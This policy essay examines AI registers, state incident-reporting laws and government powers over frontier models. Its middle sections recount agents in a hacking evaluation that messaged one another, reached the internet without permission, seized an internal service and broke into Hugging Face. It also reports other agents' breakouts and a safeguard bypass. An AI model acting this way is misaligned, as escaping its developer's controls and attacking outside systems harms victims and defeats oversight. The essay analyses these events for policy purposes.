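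## Does a register help when an AI incident happens?

An agency can't put off responding to an incident until it has the staff, as it can with a test. Suppose a hospital group in Albany finds on a Saturday morning that an AI agent has been moving around its network since Thursday. Within hours, the state official who takes the call needs to know which organization's system it is, who there can stop it, where it is running, what else it can do, and whether anyone else runs a similar system that may be doing the same to another hospital.

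A register can hold part of each answer before an incident. The rest depends on the incident, so it has to come from a report.

| Question | What a register can hold in advance | What only an incident report can supply |
|---|---|---|
| Whose system is it? | The developers it might belong to | Which of them it is |
| Whom should the official call? | Names and emergency numbers | Who is handling this incident |
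| Where does it run? | The developer's data centres and cloud providers | The machines involved, and whether any copies have got out |
| What can it do? | Test results from the last filing | What it has just done |
| Who else runs something similar? | Other developers with comparable models | What those developers should look for |

New York's register lists large developers and three contacts for each, so it will help with the first two questions but not the others. A fuller register would be hardest to replace on the last question. Tern could tell the official a lot about its own agent, but it doesn't know what its rivals are running in-house, and they are unlikely to tell it.

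*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examines how well the US federal government would cope with an AI emergency. It presents three main scenarios: a developer loses control of a model that is speeding up its own research, a foreign state steals a powerful model's weights, and people bypass the safeguards of a publicly downloadable model to develop biological weapons. It then looks for gaps in detection (whether officials would hear of the danger), escalation (whether the news would reach someone senior who understood it) and response (whether the government could act in time).

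They recommend written emergency plans with contact details for people at AI companies, compute providers and national security agencies. They add that officials may need to know in advance where the major data centres are. A register could hold all of this, and the federal scheme of 2023 to 2025 collected the locations of large clusters. Including compute providers is sensible because, if nobody at Tern answers the phone, the company that owns the machines may still be able to disconnect them.

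Many of the gaps that Wasil and colleagues found would remain even with a perfect contact list. Biden's order made developers report the results of safety tests, but a company would not have had to report a dangerous ability that an engineer noticed during ordinary work. A junior official who received an alarming report might not know whom to tell, or might tell a superior who didn't see why it was alarming. Wasil and colleagues therefore also want regular interviews with developers' staff, a hotline answered by people who can recognise an AI emergency, auditors inside companies, and drills. Their scenarios were invented, so in 2024 these gaps were informed guesses, but they can now be partly checked against the incidents of 2026.

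### What developers must report, and by when

New York and California both require frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident". In the New York State Senate's text, an event qualifies if it meets any one of four descriptions:

- someone accesses, alters or steals a frontier model's weights without authority, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
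- a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The second and fourth descriptions depend on the meaning of catastrophic risk. New York's definition requires a toll of more than fifty casualties or a billion dollars in damage, not counting a fall in a company's share value. It also requires the model to do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evade the control of its developer or user; or, with no meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did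 it. California's definition, in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), has the same four parts.

The deadlines differ more. New York gives a developer 72 hours to report an incident, starting when it determines that one has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. California gives it 15 days from discovery. In both states, if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, which might be the police instead of the office that normally receives the reports.

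The 24-hour rule applies only to something that is already a critical safety incident. Suppose a thief steals Tern's weights on Monday, and on Tuesday Tern learns that he plans to use the model against a water plant. Nobody has been hurt yet, so the theft doesn't meet the first description, and on a literal reading the 24-hour duty doesn't apply. Tern would surely call the police even without that duty.

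The incident report can also contain little information. Both states' forms must cover the date, a short plain description, the reasons the event qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The statutes don't require the forms to cover the model's name, where it is running or whether the developer has stopped it. A developer that learns more later may amend its report but doesn't have to. In New York, an official would therefore need the register's contacts to find out what the report left out.

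She won't have them for a young company with little revenue, which must report incidents but doesn't have to register. Such a company would also risk little by not reporting, because New York's civil penalties for this apply only to large developers.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills, the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report traces the warning signs back to around 26 May, when an OpenAI team saw agents leaving one another messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to a cybersecurity evaluation, and the people on call advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, after an internal service failed, responders found that someone had taken administrator-level control of it. They took the service offline and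 rebuilt it, and the evaluations resumed on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet the next day, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's live systems.

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. It had caught and contained an autonomous agent and reported the intrusion to law enforcement, but it didn't know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI didn't know either. By its own account, it contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected its data. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) dates this contact a day earlier. Another alert on 19 July led OpenAI to begin stopping the evaluation. On 20 July, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted the company again, and the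 two companies worked out that they were investigating the same event. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

OpenAI took nine days to connect the first break-in at Hugging Face with its own agents, and another day to announce it. The earlier warning signs are more troubling. Wasil and colleagues worried that an alarming report would be held up before it reached senior officials in government, but here the delay was inside the company. OpenAI concedes in its report that the leaders responsible for incident response did not see the significance of the agents' messages in early July. METR and another research organisation, Redwood Research, later reviewed the agents' behaviour, but OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period excludes every warning sign described above.

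### Would the attack have counted?

New York's law was not yet in force in July, but the attack probably would not have met its definition anyway. Nobody is known to have been hurt, which rules out the first and third descriptions. The second is closer, because the agents carried out a cyberattack without human oversight and evaded their developer's control, both of which are on the list of conduct. But a catastrophic risk probably materialises only when the deaths or the billion dollars of damage occur, and nobody has suggested losses on that scale.

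Whether the incident fits the fourth description is arguable. The agents got round OpenAI's controls. They were in an evaluation at the time, but it was meant to measure hacking skill, not to provoke them into deceiving OpenAI, so the exception for evaluations probably doesn't apply. OpenAI calls the event the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking without authorisation and says it marks a critical shift in security, which sounds like evidence of increased risk. The case is weakest on deception, because a lawyer for the company could say that its agents broke through controls without deceiving anybody. The lawyer could also say that a few stolen files fall far short of a catastrophe.

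California's officials read their nearly identical definition narrowly. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the state's Office of Emergency Services, told a hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* cites a Politico report to the same effect. LawAI, which publishes commentary on AI law, found it "far from clear" whether the hack triggered the reporting duty in California, New York or Illinois. LawAI's view seems closer to the text, but a developer with 72 hours to decide whether to report will care more about how the state reads the definition.

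Even if the law had covered the attack, the report would have come too late to prevent anything. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, so a report to New York would have been due on 23 July, two days after the public announcement. The table shows when reports would have been due if the law had also covered the warning signs.

| What OpenAI's staff knew | Due in New York (72 hours) | Due in California (15 days) |
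|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May: agents were exchanging messages and reaching the internet | 29 May | 10 June |
| 27 June: suspicious activity came from a cybersecurity evaluation | 30 June | 12 July |
| 5 July: an internal service was compromised at administrator level | 8 July | 20 July |
| 20 July: the agents had probably attacked Hugging Face | 23 July | 4 August |

With a broader definition, three reports would have been due before the break-in began on 11 July under New York's deadline, but only one under California's. Nobody outside OpenAI was in a position to ask why it had restarted its hacking tests on 7 July. An official who had read all three reports might have asked, though we can't know whether she would have, or whether the company would have changed its plans.

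Regular interviews, the first recommendation in *AI Emergency Preparedness*, might also have worked here. An official who talked to OpenAI's researchers in June could have met someone who had seen the agents' messages. Nobody would have had to decide first that the messages met a legal definition.

### Would a register have saved time?

Of the delays in the incident, a register could most plausibly have shortened the four days between Hugging Face's disclosure and OpenAI's discovery. An official with a list of perhaps six developers could have called them all on 16 July and asked each to check whether the agent was theirs. OpenAI would at first have answered, truthfully, that it had no reason to think so. But a direct question from a government might have made it search its records before the alert on 19 July. The attack on Hugging Face was over by then, so the gain would have been mostly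 for OpenAI, where agents were still breaking into more internal systems that day.

Hugging Face had also found the name of one of OpenAI's internal servers during its investigation. If a register held the network names and addresses that developers use for research, a responder could match a clue like this to a developer within minutes. New York's form doesn't include them. A company might reasonably object to providing this list, because it would also help attackers and would need frequent updates.

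A list of models would have helped less. OpenAI first described the more capable of the two models involved as "pre-release", according to KQED, but the technical report calls it a research prototype not intended for release. A rule that only requires developers to register models before deployment would not cover a model like this. A requirement to report large training runs might have covered it, if its training used more than 10^26 FLOP. The official would then have known in July that OpenAI had an unreleased model stronger than anything it sold, which is a fair reason to call OpenAI first.

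### The Medicare portal and other breaches

The second case took much longer to reach a government. An AI agent entered a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June 2026. The Australian government received a report of this 84 days later, on 10 September.

This entry would probably not meet New York's definition either. Access to a health insurance portal could expose very sensitive records, but loss of privacy doesn't count as death, bodily injury or a billion dollars of damage. The fourth description covers only deception of the developer, so it would not cover an agent that tricked the portal without bypassing its own developer's controls.

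If the entry did count, the legal deadline would depend on when the developer found out. A report on 10 September would have met New York's 72-hour limit only if the developer had no reason before 7 September to believe there was an incident. For California's 15-day limit, the cutoff is 26 August. If the developer knew in July, it would have missed both deadlines by weeks. If it found out in September, nearly all of the delay came from failing to notice the incident, which a reporting deadline doesn't address.

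A register entry probably would not have shortened the 84 days. A list of contacts is useful to an official who already suspects an AI agent, but the Australian government apparently had no reason to call anyone until 10 September. An American state's register would have been especially unlikely to help Australia. Under the reporting sections of California's and New York's laws, incident reports go to a state office, and the developer doesn't have to tell the victim. California can pass reports to its own legislature, governor and state agencies and to the federal government, but the statute doesn't mention foreign governments. New York can pass them to "other governmental entities", which might be broad enough to include Australia.

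Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days of OpenAI's announcement, according to The Next Web, and Google has also had a breach during testing. Anadolu Agency reported in July that Anthropic's models had entered three outside organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April.

These cases are the strongest argument for having a list ready. With a register, an official could have called every other frontier developer on 21 July and asked it to check its test records for agents that had reached outside systems. The disclosures came quickly anyway, perhaps because the companies had read the news. A register would matter more for a developer that didn't look, or that looked and said nothing, because the official would at least have a record of asking. It would also have mattered more if OpenAI had told only the government, because its rivals would have had no announcement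 to prompt them and somebody would have had to decide what to pass on and to whom.

### Too few reports or too many

Most of the useful warnings in the OpenAI case were near misses, which a definition that requires injury will exclude. Such a definition fits poorly with the reasoning behind California's law. The California Report on Frontier AI Policy argued that policymakers should draw on prediction, simulation and adversarial testing as well as past harms. It also called for adverse event reporting, as noted in National Law Review's *California AI Policy Report Outlines Proposed Comprehensive Regulatory Framework* (2025). New York's legislature wrote that prompt reports would inform officials about "ongoing and emerging risks". Yet three of the four descriptions in both states' definitions require an injury or catastrophic harm to have already happened.

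OpenAI has changed its position on this. In June 2026, it proposed a federal law under which companies would report incidents "involving deployed models", which would have left out the internal model that drove the attack a few weeks later. In August, it asked California to amend SB 53 to "expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). State senator Scott Wiener thinks it was a mistake to settle for a narrower law after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier bill (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

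If a broader definition required developers to report every attempt to cheat or get past a restriction, an office the size of DIGIT would receive more reports than it could read. OpenAI says that all current frontier language models sometimes look for unintended ways to score well on a task, and that it reviewed millions of model runs after the attack.

Suppose that all developers together have 10 events a year as serious as the one OpenAI found on 5 July, and 2,000 minor ones, such as an agent trying to visit a website it isn't allowed to. If developers had to report only events that injured someone, they would report none of these. If they had to report every attempt to get past a control, they would file 2,010 reports a year, or about eight each working day, and only one in 201 would be serious. If they had to report only attempts that succeeded and forced them to shut something down,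 they might report 8 of the serious events and 40 of the minor ones. One report in six would then be serious, and a small office could read all 48, but it would miss two serious events.

The middle rule would have required a report on the compromise of 5 July, when OpenAI took a service offline, but not on the alert of 27 June, because the on-call staff decided not to stop the evaluation. A company could therefore avoid reporting by leaving a misbehaving agent running. It might be better to require a report when an agent reaches something it was forbidden to reach, and to let developers send minor cases together in a monthly list.

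A register would make small reports more useful, because an official could see them side by side. She might treat one note about agents exchanging messages as a curiosity, but see a trend in three notes from the same company within six weeks, all about agents getting past their controls. To see that trend, she would need the company to name the model each time. She would also need roughly comparable reports from other developers to know whether three was a lot.

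Legislators may find it hard to agree on what counts as an incident. Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act in 2022 to make companies that run important systems report serious cyberattacks. Khan points out that four years later, the definition of a reportable incident was still not settled. She expects terms such as "critical safety incident" to cause a similar dispute. In her view, the definition determines whether a reporting law captures real events or produces "noise or nothing". State legislators avoided the delay by writing a definition into the statute, but that makes the definition harder to correct when the first large incident falls outside it.

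Under-reporting would continue under any definition. The developer is usually the first to know and decides whether the facts support a reasonable belief, so a company that investigates slowly gets more time to report. Developers may also fear that a report will invite lawsuits. Khan notes that developers of models anyone can download can't see what happens after release and so have nothing to report. Victims can fill part of this gap, because both states let the public report incidents. Hugging Face could have filed a report in California on 16 July, though it could not have said whose agent was involved. California must review developers' reports, but it can choose whether to review reports from the public.

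It isn't yet clear which problem California has. The Office of Emergency Services' page for the reporting portal, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, explains how to send an incident report or a risk summary but doesn't give the number received. From 1 January 2027, the office must produce an annual report that combines and anonymises incident information. If the first report shows no incidents for a year in which several developers' agents broke into other organisations, there will be good reason to suspect the definition of an incident. Ziosi and colleagues say that California will need to ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents, which they expect to become more frequent.

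California's annual review of its definitions may not fix this. From 2027, the Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the meanings of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but "critical safety incident" is not among the terms it must review. In New York, DIGIT can recommend changes to any part of the Act, starting with its first annual report in 2028.

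## Does knowing change anything if the agency cannot say no?

An opponent of registration can accept that a register gives officials earlier warning, helps them prioritize their work and lets them know whom to contact, and still ask what the agency will do with these advantages. Suppose a developer files a notice predicting that its next model will be able to hack into power stations. If no official can stop the release, the model comes out on the same day and does the same damage as it would have done without the notice. The state has also paid for an office and created a record that spies could steal.

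Decision theory has an exact version of this objection. The value of information is the expected result of choosing after a signal, minus the expected result of the best choice without it. Write U(a) for the result of action a, s for the signal, and E for an average weighted by probability:

V = E[max over a of E(U(a) | s)] − max over a of E(U(a))

In the first term, the official picks the best action for each signal she might receive. In the second, she picks one action and keeps to it whatever the truth turns out to be. If only one action is available to her, both terms equal the average result of that action, so their difference is zero, however accurate the signal is.

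An agency that cannot block a frontier AI model can still use what it learns from registration to prepare for the model's effects. If blocking were the only possible response, knowing would change nothing. The value of a register therefore depends on how many other actions a government can take and how much good they do.

### An invented case

Suppose Tern's new model is dangerous with probability 0.1, and a dangerous model would cause a loss of 100. The government can harden its defences, for instance by repairing software and warning power companies. This costs 2 and cuts the loss from a dangerous model to 60. Blocking the model costs 5, because people lose a useful product, but prevents the loss entirely.

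Suppose a government can't block a model that has a 0.1 probability of being dangerous. A dangerous model causes a loss of 100, or 60 if the government has hardened against it, and hardening itself adds a loss of 2. The expected loss is 0.1 × 100 = 10 if the government does nothing and 2 + 0.1 × 60 = 8 if it hardens, so without further information it should harden. With perfect information, it would harden only against dangerous models, and its expected loss would be 0.1 × (2 + 60) = 6.2. The information therefore reduces its expected loss by 1.8.

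If the government can also block models, then without information it should block every one, because a certain loss of 5 is better than an expected loss of 8. With perfect information it would block only the dangerous ones, for an expected loss of 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. The information is therefore worth 5 − 0.5 = 4.5, two and a half times as much as when the government can't block.

Information is therefore worth 1.8 to an agency that can't say no, but in this version of the case all of that gain is money saved by not hardening against harmless models. The register doesn't reduce harm, because expected damage from dangerous models is 6 whether the government hardens against every model or only the dangerous ones.

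Knowing does prevent harm if danger is rarer. When the probability of danger is 0.02, hardening against every model causes more loss than it prevents, so a government without information does nothing and loses 100 when the dangerous model arrives, while a government that knows hardens in time and loses 62. The table shows how changing one number affects the results.

| Version of the case | Hardening only: expected loss without and with information | Value | Blocking also possible: expected loss without and with information | Value |
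|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 8 and 6.2 | 1.8 | 5 and 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Probability of danger is 0.02 | 2 and 1.24 | 0.76 | 2 and 0.1 | 1.9 |
| Hardening cuts the loss only to 95 | 10 and 9.7 | 0.3 | 5 and 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Hardening cuts the loss to 10 | 3 and 1.2 | 1.8 | 3 and 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Blocking costs 50 | 8 and 6.2 | 1.8 | 8 and 5 | 3 |

The objection is nearly right in the third row, where hardening barely works, and fairly weak in the fourth. Real dangers probably fall in both. Engineers can repair a software flaw in weeks, so warning of a model that is good at cyberattack is clearly useful. Defences against a new pathogen may take years to build, so a few months' warning would help much less. Defences outside the company do little about a model that escapes its developer's control from inside it.

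The last row matters to people who think stopping a model would greatly harm the public through lost medicine, income or national strength. If the loss from blocking were greater than 62, even a government that knew the model was dangerous would harden instead, and the power to block would add nothing.

Information and the power to block also make each other more valuable. In the original case, the power to block reduces a government's loss by 3 (from 8 to 5) if it has no information and by 5.7 (from 6.2 to 0.5) if it has perfect information. Without information, a government that can block should block every model, including the nine in ten that are harmless. This is a reason to build the register first, even for someone who eventually wants licensing.

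No filing is a perfect signal. Suppose Tern's own tests flag 80 per cent of dangerous models and also 10 per cent of harmless ones. A government that can only harden would do so when the tests flag a model and otherwise do nothing, leaving an expected loss of 7.14. The tests are then worth 0.86, about half as much as perfect information. If the government could also block, they would be worth 2.15. The company names and addresses in New York's register don't change the probability of danger, so by this measure they are worth nothing until someone uses them to ask a company a question.

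Having to file could also change how Tern behaves, which the arithmetic leaves out. A company that knows officials will read its test results might fix a fault it would otherwise have tolerated, or, as Kolt and colleagues fear, it might test less.

### What a government can do without a right of refusal

Hardening has the clearest recent example. President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026 that, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), sets up a voluntary partnership for federal agencies, developers and companies that run critical infrastructure to find and repair software flaws together. The order also provides for a cybersecurity clearinghouse and gives state and local authorities more access to defensive AI tools (Rubin, Gass and colleagues, 2026). The White House launched the clearinghouse in mid-July.

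Under the order, developers may give the government access to a new model up to 30 days before its wider release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026). That is better than learning about the model on launch day, but it is a short time to repair old software in hospitals and power stations. Earlier notice of the training run could let the clearinghouse recruit people and warn the owners of old systems to expect a lot of repair work, but it would not help anyone find the flaws, because nobody would have the model yet.

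A government can also enforce laws it already has. The June order tells the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into or damage computers, or who use AI agents to take data for criminal purposes. This targets people who misuse models and does little about a developer that trains a dangerous one. A register could help by showing who is responsible for a model, as Hadfield and colleagues hoped, but no publicly known prosecution has begun with a frontier developer's filing.

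A government is a large customer, and it could also refuse to buy models from a developer that files nothing or reports alarming results. No agency is publicly known to have turned down a frontier model because of a filing. The threat would be weak against a company whose other customers bring in tens of billions of dollars, unless banks and hospitals did the same.

Export controls proved much stronger. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It runs on the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards and a more limited distribution. On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend access to both for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic chose to switch both models off for all customers. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable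 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the order the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model. Access began to return on 1 July, 19 days after the order, according to Stanciuc's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (2026).

A government with no licensing law took a model away from hundreds of millions of people, by Anthropic's count, and didn't need a register to do it. According to the Financial Express' *Why did US restrict Claude Fable?*, the concern was a way to get around Fable's safeguards. Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, reportedly raised the matter with senior officials, and Anthropic reportedly resisted a request to fix it.

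Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the government's letter gave no details of its concern, and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness. It also says that the flaws the technique exposed were minor and already known, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too. Anthropic had an obvious interest in giving this account, but if it is right, the government took on all the drawbacks of blocking a model that was no more dangerous than its competitors.

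The objection overlooks that better information could have helped here. An official with comparable test scores for Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 could have checked Anthropic's claim within a day or so, and either kept the order with better reasons or never issued it. But the government already knew something about the model. Anthropic says it had worked with US officials and UK AISI for weeks before the launch to attack Fable's safeguards. CAISI, the centre with the most relevant experience, had little part in the decision. A register would have helped only if the people who made the decision had consulted it.

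Officials can also ask a developer to change its release plans. Stan (2026) reports in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* that in June the administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with the government approving access customer by customer. The report came two weeks after the order against Anthropic, so OpenAI had a recent example of what might follow a refusal. Two people told CNBC that by July the White House was choosing which organisations could use the newest models (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). A White House official told CNBC that the White House does not approve releases.

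This kind of pressure is quick and needs no new law, but nobody outside can see the reasons for it or appeal against it. ARI complains in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* that the administration regularly prevents releases on "unspecified criteria". Such pressure can also leave other governments knowing less. In September the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold models back from British testers until American systems were secure, according to the Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). A formal duty to file with London would have given the British information that Washington could not have blocked so easily with a request.

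Publishing what it learns about a model is a gentler way for a government to apply pressure. UK AISI's report on GPT-6 Astra disclosed the model's unrequested attacks to customers and rivals, but the institute learned of them by testing the model rather than from a filing. No government is known to have published a developer's confidential filing to warn people about a model, and most current laws would make that difficult because they keep the filings secret.

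No government is known to have used emergency powers to stop a frontier model. The nearest American precedent is Biden's use of the Defense Production Act to get information from companies. ARI would create an emergency power to stop frontier models. A senior official could immediately halt development, internal use or release, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The court would require substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. Officials could hardly gather that evidence from scratch in three days, so such a power would depend on earlier filings and inspections.

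Finally, a government can change the law. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill would require companies to report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. The department could then order a slowdown or shutdown, and a company that defied an emergency order could owe $20 million a day.

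The bill probably wouldn't have covered the attack that prompted it. It applies to systems that a company offers to others and to incidents outside structured testing, but OpenAI's agents were using an unreleased model in a test. Lieu and Moran had only two days of public information to work from. If officials had known for a year how developers use unreleased models internally, somebody might have pointed out the gap.

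Legislation is too slow to deal with a particular model. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were drafting a power to block unsafe models. At the end of November the bill was still in committee. By December, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, counted three serious bills that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with such a power. Crowell & Moring (2026), in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, expects pressure for action but considers the timing uncertain because of divided government. Notice of Tern's run nine months before release would therefore do little to get a law passed in time for that model, though it might affect the rules for the one after next.

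The governments that could take most of these actions don't receive the filings. The US federal government controls exports and runs the clearinghouse, but it has had no compulsory reports from developers since January 2025. New York and California receive summaries and incident reports, but they can't control exports, and companies worry less about pressure from a state government than from the White House. The European Commission is better placed because it receives notices and can also order a provider to restrict or recall a model.

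### What Washington did with the reports of 2024

For about a year, the federal government had both the reports and the means to act on them. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, announced the compulsory survey in January 2024 without saying what the government might do with the answers. In October the Commerce Department listed the reports among its achievements. The only next step it gave for them was its proposal to collect the same information every quarter.

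Nobody is publicly known to have patched a system, opened an investigation, changed a purchase or called a company because of those reports. Under the formula, information has value only if it could have led someone to choose differently, and supporters of registration can't name a choice it changed.

The lack of known government action is weaker evidence against the reports than it seems. In the hypothetical case, even a government with perfect information does nothing about nine models in ten, because they are harmless. Nearly every model in use in 2024 fell below the reporting threshold, so officials who read the reports well might have been right to do nothing. Agencies may also have acted in secret, since much of the work concerned national security. Still, this was the only federal trial of compulsory reporting, and it gives no reason to think such reports achieve more than previously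 thought.

### What the information should be for

Supporters of registration mostly agree that officials should know more, but disagree about what officials should do with that knowledge. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Haydn Belfield, then at Cambridge, treats notice as the first stage of a longer process. He describes how notice of a training run could lead to a requirement for approval, and how other reporting duties could gradually become stricter. Reports on a company's security would become a binding standard, reports on data centres would lead to audits, and developers' test results would be replaced by independent tests that a regulator could use to decide on release.

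Belfield would also give the government leverage over companies from the start. A developer that refused to take part would not be allowed to build up the thousands of advanced chips it needs, and the authorities should halt any frontier run that breaks the notification rules. In the example's table, he wants a government to move from the hardening columns to the blocking columns as it learns. His plan assumes that frontier training will keep needing enormous, visible data centres, and he accepts that the case weakens if better algorithms or training spread over many sites change that.

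*The Closing Window*, by Peter Barnett of MIRI, examines what a government would need if it later decided to restrain AI development. The government would have to know where the chips are and what the newest models can do, so Barnett considers tracking necessary but nowhere near enough. He recommends mandatory reports on capabilities, incidents and hardware stocks, protection for whistleblowers, and possibly inspectors permanently stationed inside companies.

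Barnett also shows that a block on release may come too late. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 chips or more, but running one takes only a few, and the weights of the largest open models fit into about one terabyte. Once a dangerous model exists, its developer can't prove that it has deleted every copy. If so, a block prevents the whole loss only if it comes before or during training, when the developer knows least about what the model will do. A licence to release would therefore share some of a register's weakness.

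Barnett makes a good case for recording where the chips are, but a weaker one for collecting test results. He thinks no reliable sign will show officials that they are about to pass a point of no return. He concludes that governments should act early to keep their options open, because tracking costs little now and hardware that has spread widely is hard to find again. Test results, however, would mainly help a government decide when to act, and if he is right, they won't reliably show that a point of no return is near.

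ARI wants standards and independent checks alongside transparency, and calls the three inseparable. An official who reads that Tern's model completes 40 per cent of its test attacks needs a standard to judge whether that is too many and an independent examiner to check whether the figure is right. Under ARI's plan, government teams would examine whether a developer follows its own safety framework and whether the framework is good enough. Developers would report every quarter on how far AI has taken over their research, including the share of the AI's work that a human checks, and would report any material change within four business days.

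Anthropic has drafted a bill with a narrower power to stop a model. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), developers would publish safety plans and report incidents, and outside evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent danger to the Commerce Department. The department could stop a model only by persuading a federal judge in Washington that the model posed a near-term risk of catastrophe from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or its own escape from control. The thresholds for casualties and damage would be the same as in California's and New York's laws. No other federal agency could suspend a model. Anthropic had recently lost two models to an export order, but this last rule would not have covered that order because Commerce issued it in June.

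Ziosi and colleagues argue in their Carnegie report that disclosure will mainly be useful later. Policymakers face what they call an evidence dilemma, because acting too early may entrench bad rules and waiting may leave people exposed. California's law is meant to ease this by making companies produce evidence that later laws can use. The action in the formula is then a legislative vote some years from now, and even an agency with no powers today can contribute to it. This only works if the evidence is honest, so Ziosi and colleagues pair disclosure with government verification. They accept that California still has to strengthen its ability to evaluate companies' claims.

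Some people would require only disclosure. In *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, the Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, praises SB 53 for leaving out approval before release. It argues that experts don't yet agree on what counts as dangerous behaviour in a model, so rules should follow demonstrated risks, and companies need room to experiment in the meantime. This is a reasonable objection to blocking releases, because a regulator without good standards would stop many harmless models, which could do more harm than it prevented. The argument is less convincing when the first clear proof of a danger could be a disaster such as an epidemic, because officials would then learn about the danger too late to use most of what they learned.

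Recent experience gives some support to both ARI and Carnegie. Disclosure of the Hugging Face attack led to a bill within days, so public information can move legislators. The government's treatment of Fable 5 suggests that officials with power but no agreed standard will act on weak evidence. The case for disclosure alone would be stronger if its supporters could show what an official should do when she reads something alarming.

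### False reassurance

In theory, information can't hurt an official who reads it correctly, because she can always ignore it, but it can hurt one who trusts it too much. Suppose the government can only harden, and Tern's tests catch just 40 per cent of dangerous models and never flag a harmless one. After a clean report, the probability of danger falls from 10 per cent to 6.25 per cent. Hardening lowers the official's expected loss whenever that probability is above 5 per cent, so she should still harden, and her expected loss stays at 8. If she takes the clean report as proof of safety and does nothing, her expected loss rises to 8.48, which is higher than it would have been without the report.

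This mistake is easy to make. Tern truthfully reports that it found no dangerous abilities, but an official with a hundred pages to read doesn't ask how thoroughly Tern looked. Tern would file the same report if its model recognised the test and behaved well in it. People outside the office know even less. New York has checked only a form, but a bank that finds Tern on the state's list may think the state has checked Tern's models.

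Governments can create the same impression without a register. The White House finalised its voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but still hadn't published it on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The public had been told that testing existed but could not judge whether it was any good. The relevant comparison is therefore between a register and what people would otherwise rely on, which is often a developer's own announcement.

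An agency can reduce the danger by recording how much testing stands behind each result. Under ARI's scheme, a developer that complied would get no immunity and no presumption in its favour if someone sued, so Tern could not tell a court that its model must have been safe because the government had its file. Neither measure would stop a tired official from skimming, and the only real remedy for that is independent testing of the model.

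### When a filing becomes a permission

Some critics worry instead that the agency will gain the power to say no, and they have evidence. Belfield expects existing structures to create pressure to close loopholes, which he considers an advantage. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the June order expressly denies any intention to create a system of licensing or advance approval, yet within a month officials were approving GPT-5.6's customers. By December Senator Adam Schiff had introduced the MONITOR Act, which would require approval before release. Hashim and colleagues thought it would in effect formalise what the administration was already doing.

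But none of this grew out of a register, because the federal government didn't have one after ending compulsory reporting seventeen months before the order against Anthropic. Officials moved from voluntary access to something close to permission because the models had become frightening and no law set out how to respond. Washington interfered with releases even though it was kept ignorant of training runs. A critic could fairly answer that early access to models, even when voluntary, serves the same purpose as a register, since it gives officials something to object to before the launch. That is a reason to be careful about what officials may do with what they receive.

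To keep registration from becoming approval, a legislature could write into the law that a complete filing takes effect on receipt and that officials may not delay a model because of its filing. It could also have the whole law expire unless legislators renew it, as ARI's plan would after nine years. A later legislature could repeal these provisions, but it would have to do so in public.

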